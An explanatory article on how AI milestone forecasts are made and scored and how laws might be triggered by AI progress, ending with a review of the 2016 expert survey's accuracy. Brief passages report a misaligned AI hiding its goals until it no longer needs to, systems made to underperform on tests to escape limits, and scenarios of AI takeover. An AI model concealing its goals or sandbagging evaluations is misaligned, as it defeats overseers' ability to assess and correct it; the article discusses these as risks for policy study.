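# How reliable forecasts of AI milestone dates are, and what happens when laws depend on them

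## Forecasts, milestones and legal triggers

An AI milestone is an achievement in artificial intelligence whose date people try to forecast. Some milestones are narrow, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a gold medal in a mathematics competition. The best-known broad milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers, amateur forecasters, traders and AI companies forecast when such milestones will be reached. Lawmakers can use these forecasts to time rules so that they take effect before harm occurs, but not so early that they burden systems that pose no danger.

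The examples below use an invented milestone, a score of 90% on the "Linden Exam". This fictional exam is a set of 500 engineering problems that the Linden Institute, also fictional, keeps secret and uses to test AI systems.

### Where the dates come from

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI system will reach 90% on the Linden Exam by the end of 2027. She puts the chance at 40% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029, 70% by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2036. The last 10% covers later dates and "never". This is a full probability distribution, and it contains both simpler kinds of forecast: a probability by a given year (40% by the end of 2028) and a median date (2029, the year in which the running total passes 50%). A median date is easy to misread as the year when the milestone will happen. A planner who hears only "2029" does not learn that the engineer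 sees a 30% chance that the milestone comes after 2031 or never.

Expert surveys collect such judgements from many AI researchers. Surveyors either give a probability and ask for the year, or give a year and ask for the probability, and usually publish the median answer. A headline year can therefore be the median of individual medians, which hides both how uncertain each respondent is and how much respondents disagree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit surveys with reaching people who know the technical work directly, but add that knowing a field is a different skill from forecasting it.

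Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from anyone who signs up and score their accuracy. On Metaculus, one of the larger platforms, users can revise a forecast until the question closes, and the site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. For questions about when something will happen, users enter a probability distribution over dates. A tournament is a batch of questions on one theme, often with prize money that the organisers divide according to accuracy. Researchers also run tournaments to compare groups, such as subject experts and superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accuracy on short-range questions.

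In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of stating a probability. A price of 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the Linden milestone arrives by the end of 2028 implies a probability of roughly 40%. Traders with better information can profit by trading on it, which moves the price. This works less well for distant milestones because, as Sarma and colleagues note, bettors' money stays locked up until the question resolves, and a rich trader can move the price in a market with few participants.

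The remaining source is a model that extends a trend. Some modellers project the growth of computing power until it reaches an anchor, such as an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Others extend a measure of ability, such as the task time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation group METR, defines this as the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an AI system succeeds with a given reliability, usually half the time. If the best system had a task time horizon of 10 hours and the figure doubled every six months, it would reach 160 hours, about a month of work, after four doublings, which would take two years. If it doubled every four months, it would take 16 months. A modeller can put ranges on the inputs to produce a distribution of dates, but the result still depends heavily on the model's assumptions. METR (2026)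 cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one assumption about how sharply growth will speed up can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

METR treats the task time horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of how long an AI system works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The task time horizon is also unrelated to the forecast horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and learning the answer. For example, a forecast made in January 2027 that AI will manage month-long tasks by January 2030 has a forecast horizon of three years and concerns a task time horizon of one month.

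### One question from wording to resolution

Someone has to decide whether a forecast came true, and "Will AI master engineering by 2029?" gives that person no criteria for deciding. The question fails what Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call the clairvoyance test, after an idea of the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. Even someone who had watched every AI system at work in 2029 would need a definition of "master" to answer this one.

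A better version is "Will an AI system score at least 90% on the Linden Exam before 1 January 2029?" Below the title come the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when the forecast has come true:

> This question resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2029 (UTC), the Linden Institute publishes a score of 90% or higher that a single AI system earned on the 2027 edition of the exam, on its first attempt and without human help. Scores from developers' own tests do not count. If the Institute stops publishing scores, the resolver will rely on the Institute's private records. Otherwise the question resolves No.

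Nearly every phrase in that wording prevents a possible dispute. Without "first attempt", a developer could run a system a thousand times and submit the best result. The Institute could also change the milestone by changing the exam if the wording didn't specify the "2027 edition". The sentence about private records provides a fallback if the expected source disappears.

The question opens on 1 February 2027 and closes at the deadline, so a forecast made on the first day has a forecast horizon of almost two years. The question also needs a resolver, the person, panel or body that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a named individual or group, called a Resolution Council.

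In March 2028 a developer announces that its new system scored 93%. The forecasts jump, but the resolver leaves the question open because the developer ran the test itself. In October the Institute publishes its own result for the same system, 91% on the first attempt, and the resolver marks the question Yes. Some engineers object that the system still cannot plan a bridge. They may well be right, but the criteria don't require that, so the answer stays Yes. Under the same wording, the answer would have been No if the Institute had tested the system in December 2028 and published the 91% on 3 January 2029, even though the system would have done exactly what forecasters expected by the deadline.

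The question could also end in two ways that leave everyone without a score. If the Institute published the 91% and then withdrew it without ever explaining why, nobody could tell what had happened, and Metaculus would call the question Ambiguous. If the facts were clear but the question didn't cover them, Metaculus would annul it. For example, the criteria might not have specified which edition of the exam counted, and the Institute might have issued an easier one in 2028.

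Metaculus describes resolution criteria as "akin to a legal contract". The comparison is a good one, except that a forecasting site can cancel a question with a gap in its criteria and only annoy some forecasters, while a court or regulator facing the same gap in a statute usually has to decide whether the duty exists.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two common ways to judge a forecaster's record once questions resolve. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster has said "70%" a hundred times, about seventy of those events occurred.

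The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. Then average over the N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose the engineer made three forecasts. She gave 40% to the Linden milestone, which happened, so she scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. She gave 90% to a second milestone that happened, which scores 0.01, and 20% to a third that did not, which scores 0.04. Her average is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

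Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A simpler rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under that rule higher scores are better, and someone who believed 80% would expect to score 0.68 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a different proper rule, based on logarithms, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

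Calibration alone is a weaker compliment than it sounds. Take ten milestones, of which five arrive on time, and three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 arrived | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on the other five | 4 of the first five arrived, 1 of the others | Yes | 0.16 |
| Cy | 100% on Ben's first five, 0% on the others | The same | No | 0.20 |

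Ada's calibration is perfect, and she is no help to anyone who wants to know which milestones to prepare for. Cy is badly overconfident but still beats her, because he can tell the likely milestones from the unlikely ones. The Brier score splits into parts that show this:

Brier score = calibration error − information + uncertainty

With forecasts grouped by stated probability, the calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, weighted by group size. It is zero for Ada and Ben and (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for Cy. The information term is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate. Ada has one group, so hers is zero. For Ben and Cy it is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the events. With an overall rate of one half, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for everybody. Ben's score is therefore 0 −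 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Statisticians call the information term "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) makes the general point that a forecaster who never varies, like Ada, can be perfectly calibrated and still unable to tell one case from another.

The uncertainty term also serves as a benchmark, because it is the score anyone would get by always stating the average rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful only if it does better. A low score can therefore look more impressive than it is. If only one of twenty milestones arrives, a person who says "5%" every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any particular milestone. Because the benchmark depends on the average rate, scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. The platform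 GJ Open, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, uses a relative score as its main measure, comparing each forecaster with the crowd.

None of this helps much in judging a single forecast. The milestone's arrival does not make the engineer's 40% forecast wrong. Calibration can be measured only over many resolved questions, and the first arrival of AGI, on any one definition, resolves just one.

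### Four ways to tie a rule to AI progress

A trigger is a condition that, once met, switches a legal or contractual duty on or off. Drafters already distinguish fixed dates from events that may never happen. The sample clauses in Adams Drafting's *MSCD5 Quick Reference for the Categories of Contract Language* (2023) use "terminates" for an agreement that ends on a named day, but "will terminate" for one that ends when a company lists on the stock market. For AI, it helps to distinguish four kinds of trigger. Part 3 of a hypothetical statute requires developers to submit engineering AI systems for state inspection before release.

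| Trigger | Invented clause | What someone must establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Part 3 takes effect on 1 January 2030." | Nothing beyond the date |
| Event | "Part 3 takes effect when the Commissioner certifies that an AI system has scored 90% or higher on the Linden Exam." | Whether the milestone has arrived |
| Threshold | "Part 3 applies to any developer that trains a system with more than 10²⁷ computing operations." | How much computing the developer used |
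| Forecast | "Part 3 takes effect when the Technology Office's annual report puts the chance of a 90% Linden score within two years above 50%." | The figure in the report |

Drafters who use a date trigger do any forecasting when they write the law. Often the date involves no AI forecast. MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates* explains that legislatures commonly delay a law so that agencies and businesses can prepare. The date depends on a forecast when the drafters pick 2030 because they expect capable systems by then. If the Linden milestone arrives in October 2028, Part 3 will take effect more than a year late. If it arrives in 2036, developers will have spent six years on inspections that the drafters meant for more capable systems.

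With an event trigger, the drafters don't have to guess the date. Instead, the Commissioner must decide, with legal force, whether the event has happened. That decision raises every problem in the Linden question, and a developer's lawyers will probably dispute it. The drafters still have to predict that inspection will become worthwhile at a 90% score. They must also choose which stage of progress should trigger the law. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the point when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. These stages could be years apart. An inspection rule probably needs to take effect at the first stage, while a retraining scheme for engineers could wait for the third.

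A threshold trigger is attractive mainly because it replaces the judgement with a measurement. Its drafters predict that the measured quantity will keep tracking whatever worries them. That may fail for training compute, the total computation used to build a system, because developers can learn to get the same ability from less compute or stop just short of the threshold. Sarma and colleagues call such input measures comparatively observable but crude, and add that the figures are often proprietary and hard to verify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, accepts thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and recommends having a way to update the number or replace the measure.

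The forecast trigger is the only one whose operation depends on a prediction. The Technology Office must make a new forecast each year, and the duty begins when the figure passes 50%, even if the milestone is not then reached. This gives the state advance warning, whereas the event trigger can operate only after a system has already reached 90%. Calibration alone would not make the forecast trigger work well, because an office that forecast the same long-run average every year, as Ada does, could be perfectly calibrated and either never set off Part 3 or set it off in the first report. The Office's report might also change the outcome it forecasts, if developers hurried releases to get ahead of the inspections.

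Drafters can combine these, often by adding a backstop date to an event trigger. This is a fixed day on which the rule takes effect even if the trigger has not operated, as in "or on 1 January 2032, whichever comes first". Part 3 would then take effect even if the Commissioner never certified anything or the Institute closed. Drafters still have to choose a date, but they can base it on how long they are willing to wait for someone to say that AI has reached the milestone, rather than on a forecast of when it will.

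## Four views on whether law should rest on AI forecasts

The drafters of Part 3 could use any of these triggers, or none. People in AI policy disagree about which they should choose, and the answer depends largely on how much anyone can know in advance. Some would plan by the best available forecast and revise it often. Others would write the rules now and have them take effect once specified capabilities are observed. A third group would keep AI milestones out of automatic rules altogether, and a fourth would ban the most dangerous milestone before anyone reaches it.

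### Plan by the forecast

The AI Futures Project is the best-known defender of explicit dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding in 2027 and speed up AI research. Within about a year they become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months, just long enough to prevent this.

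Eli Lifland, one of the authors, defended this level of detail in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). He conceded that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said a concrete story gives other people a place to start, because they can point to the step they think would not happen. Most of the details will be wrong, however. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario assigns to its AI systems. He also explained why the authors did not simply write down the most likely event for each month. If each month has an independent 3% chance of an upheaval, the most likely outcome for any given month is no upheaval, yet the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

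The year in the title was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. His median was later by publication, so the title did not mean even odds by 2027, though the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years.

The group has kept changing its forecast dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. By July 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research, a slightly different milestone, was the end of 2028, as he said in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. The AI Futures Project now updates its forecasts several times a year, and in February 2026 it graded its own predictions for 2025.

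People who plan by forecasts regard such revisions as a strength. Sarma and colleagues also think that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little to decision-makers, and that they should pay more attention to the general shift towards earlier dates. That seems right for contingency planning, but it doesn't help someone drafting a date trigger, who has to choose a specific year.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025 as a reason to listen to the team. Alexander rewrote drafts of *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge of the team's work.

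The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario which its authors call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan to Rodriguez: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread the technology widely and keep the progress reversible. The last principle rests on a forecast that the world's computing power will keep growing, so that a race restarted after the deal collapsed could have ten or even a hundred times as much. The plan would therefore have the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal. Its authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

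*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, lists ways for the US government to slow AI development. The government could, for example, make companies spend 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Forecasts matter most here for deciding when to start. The authors are confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median dates for it range from 2027 to 2030, which is partly why they disagree about whether to start immediately. They also argue against waiting for the milestone itself, because by the time people agree that it has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones.

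Their ideal rule would give forecasts legal force. Outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep the weighted average of those estimates below a cap. In the authors' example, the assessors put the chance of takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed and around 40% under the rule, which for three companies comes to roughly 1% a month. The authors call this enormously high and compare it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow.

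This is almost purely a forecast trigger, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges its weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. The limits on computing power are cruder, but an auditor can check them.

Outsiders have attacked the modelling behind *AI 2027*, and one of them, who writes as titotal, concluded that people should prefer plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the technical criticism but not that conclusion. It argues that inaction is "a bet too", because inaction relies on some other, unstated model of the future. There may also be no plan that works on every timeline. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into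 state-level policy straight away, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first, and a compromise would serve neither case well. That example is about careers, and the argument is weaker for statutes because legislators can add review and backstop dates.

Policymakers can also plan with forecasts without writing a year into law. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, argues that policy should take timeline predictions into account without trying to match their detail. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, tests proposals by tracing their effects through an imagined scenario, and some that looked good at first fail. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* holds that lasting disagreement among informed people calls for a broad spread of dates, and notes that many of those people have broad distributions themselves. Anyone who accepts that should be reluctant to base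 a law on any single median.

### Commit now, act on observed signs

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to avoid relying on forecast dates. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI system has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. One of his examples is a system that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure users could not easily get such help from it.

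Someone who expects that capability in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can sign the same commitment. If the capability never appears, the developer never has to slow down. AI companies have built safety frameworks on this pattern and revised them repeatedly.

Like any event trigger, the commitment still depends on its drafters picking the right capability. They also have to guess that developers can have the protections ready when it appears. A developer that starts security work only after a positive test may face a long delay or strong pressure to reinterpret the test.

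Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit, observable triggers for reassessment. Two examples are AI systems independently completing software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In either case, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

They would also tie each policy to one of their stages of progress. Security measures would depend on the first appearance of a capability, and support for workers would depend on measured job losses and wages. But governments need years to fund and build retraining and unemployment schemes, so some of the work has to start before the losses appear. Research funding should continue throughout, since stopping and starting it with each new forecast is costly.

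All this depends on someone being able to detect the signs. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate advanced AI and track its capabilities, so that policymakers can judge whether to add safeguards. OpenAI would have to obey those safeguards, which gives it a reason to prefer monitoring to immediate limits. But Winter and Bullock (2026), who are outside the AI companies, recommend something similar in *Radical Optionality*. They would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

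The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also supports preparing now, even though it considers the risks of automated AI research poorly understood. One of its reasons is political. It argues that if AI causes disruption and the government has prepared nothing, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned laws, such as a broad ban on new data centres. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, from the same institute, takes the same approach. A low-regret measure is one that a government would be glad to have taken, or would at least regret little, even if the feared capability came late.

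The signs could come too late or be misleading. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that AI could have "hidden failures". A capable system whose goals differed from its developers' might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Companies could also make their systems underperform on tests to avoid tighter limits, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Sarma and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if AGI-level capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, observing and then adjusting may be unrealistic, because governments may have to make the biggest decisions before they have the evidence.

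### Keep milestones out of automatic rules

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any milestone will show when to act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and safety concerns slow its use where mistakes could cause serious harm. A laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to when AI will affect society. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they add that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

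They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to prevent harm where possible and absorb it otherwise. For example, secure systems and good backups help protect a hospital whether AI becomes an expert hacker in 2027 or 2040, and they also help against human hackers. The hospital can install the backups without waiting for anyone to certify anything. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the related point that a new capability does not by itself show that attackers have gained on defenders, because practical obstacles may still stop the attackers.

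Sarma and colleagues then warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on context that people can't foresee. One example is MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it, against roughly 90% for human experts. If legislators had decided that year that a score of 85% would mark expert-level AI, GPT-4 would have set off the trigger in 2023, when it scored 86.4%. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that the trigger should not apply, because researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options 57% of the time, a sign that it might have seen the questions in training.

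More ordinary legal terms can also be hard to define. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute was commenting on a proposed framework under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate AI systems before release. The Center could not block a release, and developers could release their systems if it missed its deadline. Under such a rule, a well-worded test would accomplish little if the Center lacked the staff to run it in time.

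Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessment triggers but warn against trip wires. These positions are consistent because a reassessment trigger requires a decision when the threshold is met, while with a trip wire the decision has been made in advance. In the Linden case, a trip wire would read "Part 3 takes effect when an AI system scores 90%." A reassessment trigger would read "When an AI system scores 90%, the Commissioner must publish within 60 days a review of whether Part 3 should take effect." If it turned out that the system had memorised the exam, the trip wire would have imposed inspections on a whole industry, while the reassessment trigger would only have required the state to carry out a review.

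The drawback is that a review can end without any action. Sarma and colleagues support their warning by observing that policy did not change dramatically when AI systems passed professional exams or when difficult benchmarks became too easy for them. But no law had tied a response to those results. The same history could support Karnofsky's approach, since it suggests that governments let milestones pass when they have not committed to a response beforehand. Sarma and colleagues also accept some commitments in security. They say that the AI companies' capability-based frameworks follow the right logic there, and that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which is fairly close to planning by the forecast.

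### Prohibit the milestone in advance

The case for a prohibition is that an event trigger makes little sense if the event might end the government's ability to respond. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

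The AI Futures Project accepts much of the premise. It writes that assessing risk after the fact does not work when a single failure is irreversible, and Kokotajlo's hidden failures are a reason not to treat a system's good behavior as proof that it is safe. But its practical conclusions differ. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Unlike the 2025 statement, the group's plan has a target year, 2040, although the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned how to make AI systems reliably share human goals.

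A prohibition also changes who benefits from doubt. Under an ordinary event trigger, the rule does not apply while people dispute whether the milestone has arrived, so developers gain from delay and ambiguity. The proposed ban, however, stays in force while people dispute whether scientists have reached consensus. Supporters would call that the right default for an irreversible risk. Opponents can reply that a single determined group of sceptics might keep the ban in place forever, since the statement does not name anyone to decide when consensus exists.

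The harder problem is deciding what to ban. The law has to stop developers before they build superintelligence, so in practice it must restrict something that comes earlier, such as very large training runs. The drafters must then predict which earlier steps lead to superintelligence, so they face the same objection about badly chosen thresholds that Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters would raise against any other trigger.

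Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement in the findings of his draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, energy costs and other matters. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. Congress would therefore decide when the condition is met, which avoids any argument about whether AI has reached a milestone.

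The draft still uses forecasts to argue for the moratorium. Its findings include a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that AI will fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. If that automation hasn't happened by Suleyman's date, the moratorium's legal conditions will be unaffected, but its opponents will have an easy argument against it.

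In September 2026 Semafor reported that Sanders was also planning a bill to impose a ban, which became the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi has taken a narrower position, telling a House hearing that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A rule about release would not cover a system that became dangerous while its developer was still using it privately.

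### Where the views part

Accurate forecasts for the next year or two matter to almost everyone here. Regulators who plan by forecasts need them to set deadlines, and regulators who wait for signs need them to judge how soon to hire evaluators and prepare protections. Such forecasts matter least to people who favour a prohibition, who want the ban in force whatever the date.

Accuracy over several years matters more for statutes because they often take years to pass and come into force. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters may be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions but badly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. If so, a good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead would not justify a date trigger for 2032, though it might justify a forecast trigger that uses only one-year forecasts.

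A forecast can also be accurate about a milestone that no longer means what people expected. In a discussion of *Broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter predicted that vague milestones would become much less useful as AI approached them. The author agreed that they were vague, but knew of no crisp, verifiable definitions that would serve the same purpose. Karnofsky's approach is equally exposed to this problem, because the capability it names has to remain a good sign of danger until someone tests for it.

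It is also unclear whether a resolver can decide fairly when billions of dollars depend on the decision. Forecasting platforms settle disputes in which the loser loses points or a small prize. A company facing a halt to its main product will spend far more on the dispute, and may control much of the evidence. If no resolver could withstand that pressure, the case for fixed dates, or for measures that need no finding, would be much stronger.

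People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late. Acting too early burdens useful work and may favour large companies that can afford to comply, but waiting too long may leave a harm that nobody can undo.

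## How accurate surveyed experts and superforecasters have been

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, claims that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". If experts always expected milestones too late, people drafting laws could correct the error by moving every date earlier. Three sets of forecasts are now old enough to test the claim: a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, predictions of benchmark scores that professional forecasters began making in 2021, and a 2022 tournament of subject experts and superforecasters.

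### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw only a random few of these, so some medians are based on answers from as few as 24 people. A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

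Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the 32 milestones in early 2023. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of them by then, and he judged that AI had met ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. To look for bias, he rescored the forecasts with every milestone 1.5 times as far away, which worsened the score to 0.26, and with every milestone 1.5 times as close, which worsened it to 0.29. On average, then, the respondents' dates were not strongly biased towards being too early or too late.

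Levermore's table makes it possible to rebuild the score. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, and Levermore used the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed. That puts 24 milestones at 10% (he rounded four up, because even their 10% dates lay ahead), seven at 50%, and one, winning the World Series of Poker, at 90%. AI had met six of the 24, three of the seven, and the poker milestone:

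Brier score = (6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21

The respondents' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time, but that is a low standard. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) were met, and someone who had answered 31% for every milestone would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known that rate. The information term, one of the Brier score's three parts, is only about 0.02, and most of that comes from the poker milestone alone. The respondents got the overall pace about right but had little idea which milestones would come first.

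Levermore, more generously, sees slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would move fastest, because shuffling the dates among the milestones at random gave a score of 0.31. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average score over every possible shuffle of these probabilities would be about 0.27. The respondents' advantage over chance was therefore smaller than his comparison suggests.

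The score also depends heavily on individual rulings. Scott Alexander disputed several of them in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, and Levermore changed two. He decided that AI had not beaten the best players of the computer game Starcraft after all, and that it could explain its own moves in a game. These changes raised the score from the 0.19 he had originally published to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second ruling, because a 50% forecast, like the one for Starcraft, scores 0.25 whatever happens. Levermore also accepted that it would be reasonable to count the milestone of writing a good high-school essay, which a Microsoft chatbot reached just after his cut-off. Counting it would have brought the total to eleven milestones and the score to 0.24. A single ruling can therefore move the score by about ten times the margin by which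 the respondents beat a flat 31% forecast.

Levermore acknowledges much of this. His 90% confidence interval for the number of milestones met runs from seven to fifteen. He counted only achievements that labs had made public, although the survey had asked what labs could do if they tried. For example, respondents gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a simple video game, by 2022. AI had not beaten them by then, but Levermore thinks this was mainly because no lab seriously tried. He concludes only that the results should make people slightly more inclined to trust the experts' other dates.

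In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared each median forecast with the year AI reached the milestone. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median and six came later, and he called the respondents' overall view of progress "just right".

That balance comes from two opposite errors. The respondents were too hopeful about the milestones they thought closest, many of which involved games or robots, and too cautious about several they put ten years away, most of which involved language or code. In Alexander's table, nine milestones have medians before 2023, and AI reached only one, poker, by its median year. Three came up to a year late, and five, including Angry Birds and laundry, had not arrived when he wrote. All six early arrivals had a median of 2026, so none could have been late yet.

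### How the milestones have fared since 2023

More than ten years after the survey, 28 of the 32 median dates have passed. One of the most recent was for a robot beating the best human runners over 5 km, which respondents expected in 2026. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing, running faster than the human world record (Associated Press, 2026). The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) gives the robot's time as 50 minutes 26 seconds, against the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds, and reports that it navigated the course by itself. At that average pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has.

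The survey median was exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because 15 of the 32 milestones had a median of exactly ten years. Respondents appear to have answered "ten years" when a task seemed hard but not absurd, and some of those answers were bound to be right.

Their forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. The median date for proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes AI proving dozens of theorems. She had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top journal that year. Within months she thought she had been wrong, though she found the case more ambiguous when she looked closer. AI systems have since proved results well above that standard. A strict resolver could still refuse to count the milestone, because Levermore's version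 requires AI to generate the theorems as well as prove them. If the milestone does count as met, the median was 40 years too late. The respondents also expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051, and it almost certainly can already.

The full distribution was less misleading than the median. Respondents gave the theorem milestone a 10% chance by 2026, so anyone who read the whole forecast would have known it could come this soon. The Putnam forecast is harder to defend, since respondents gave that milestone only a 10% chance even by 2031.

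Grace's team repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and 740 respondents, nearly all new. The table compares Alexander's figures for both surveys with what happened, with the 2026 results added.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | AI first met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
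| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
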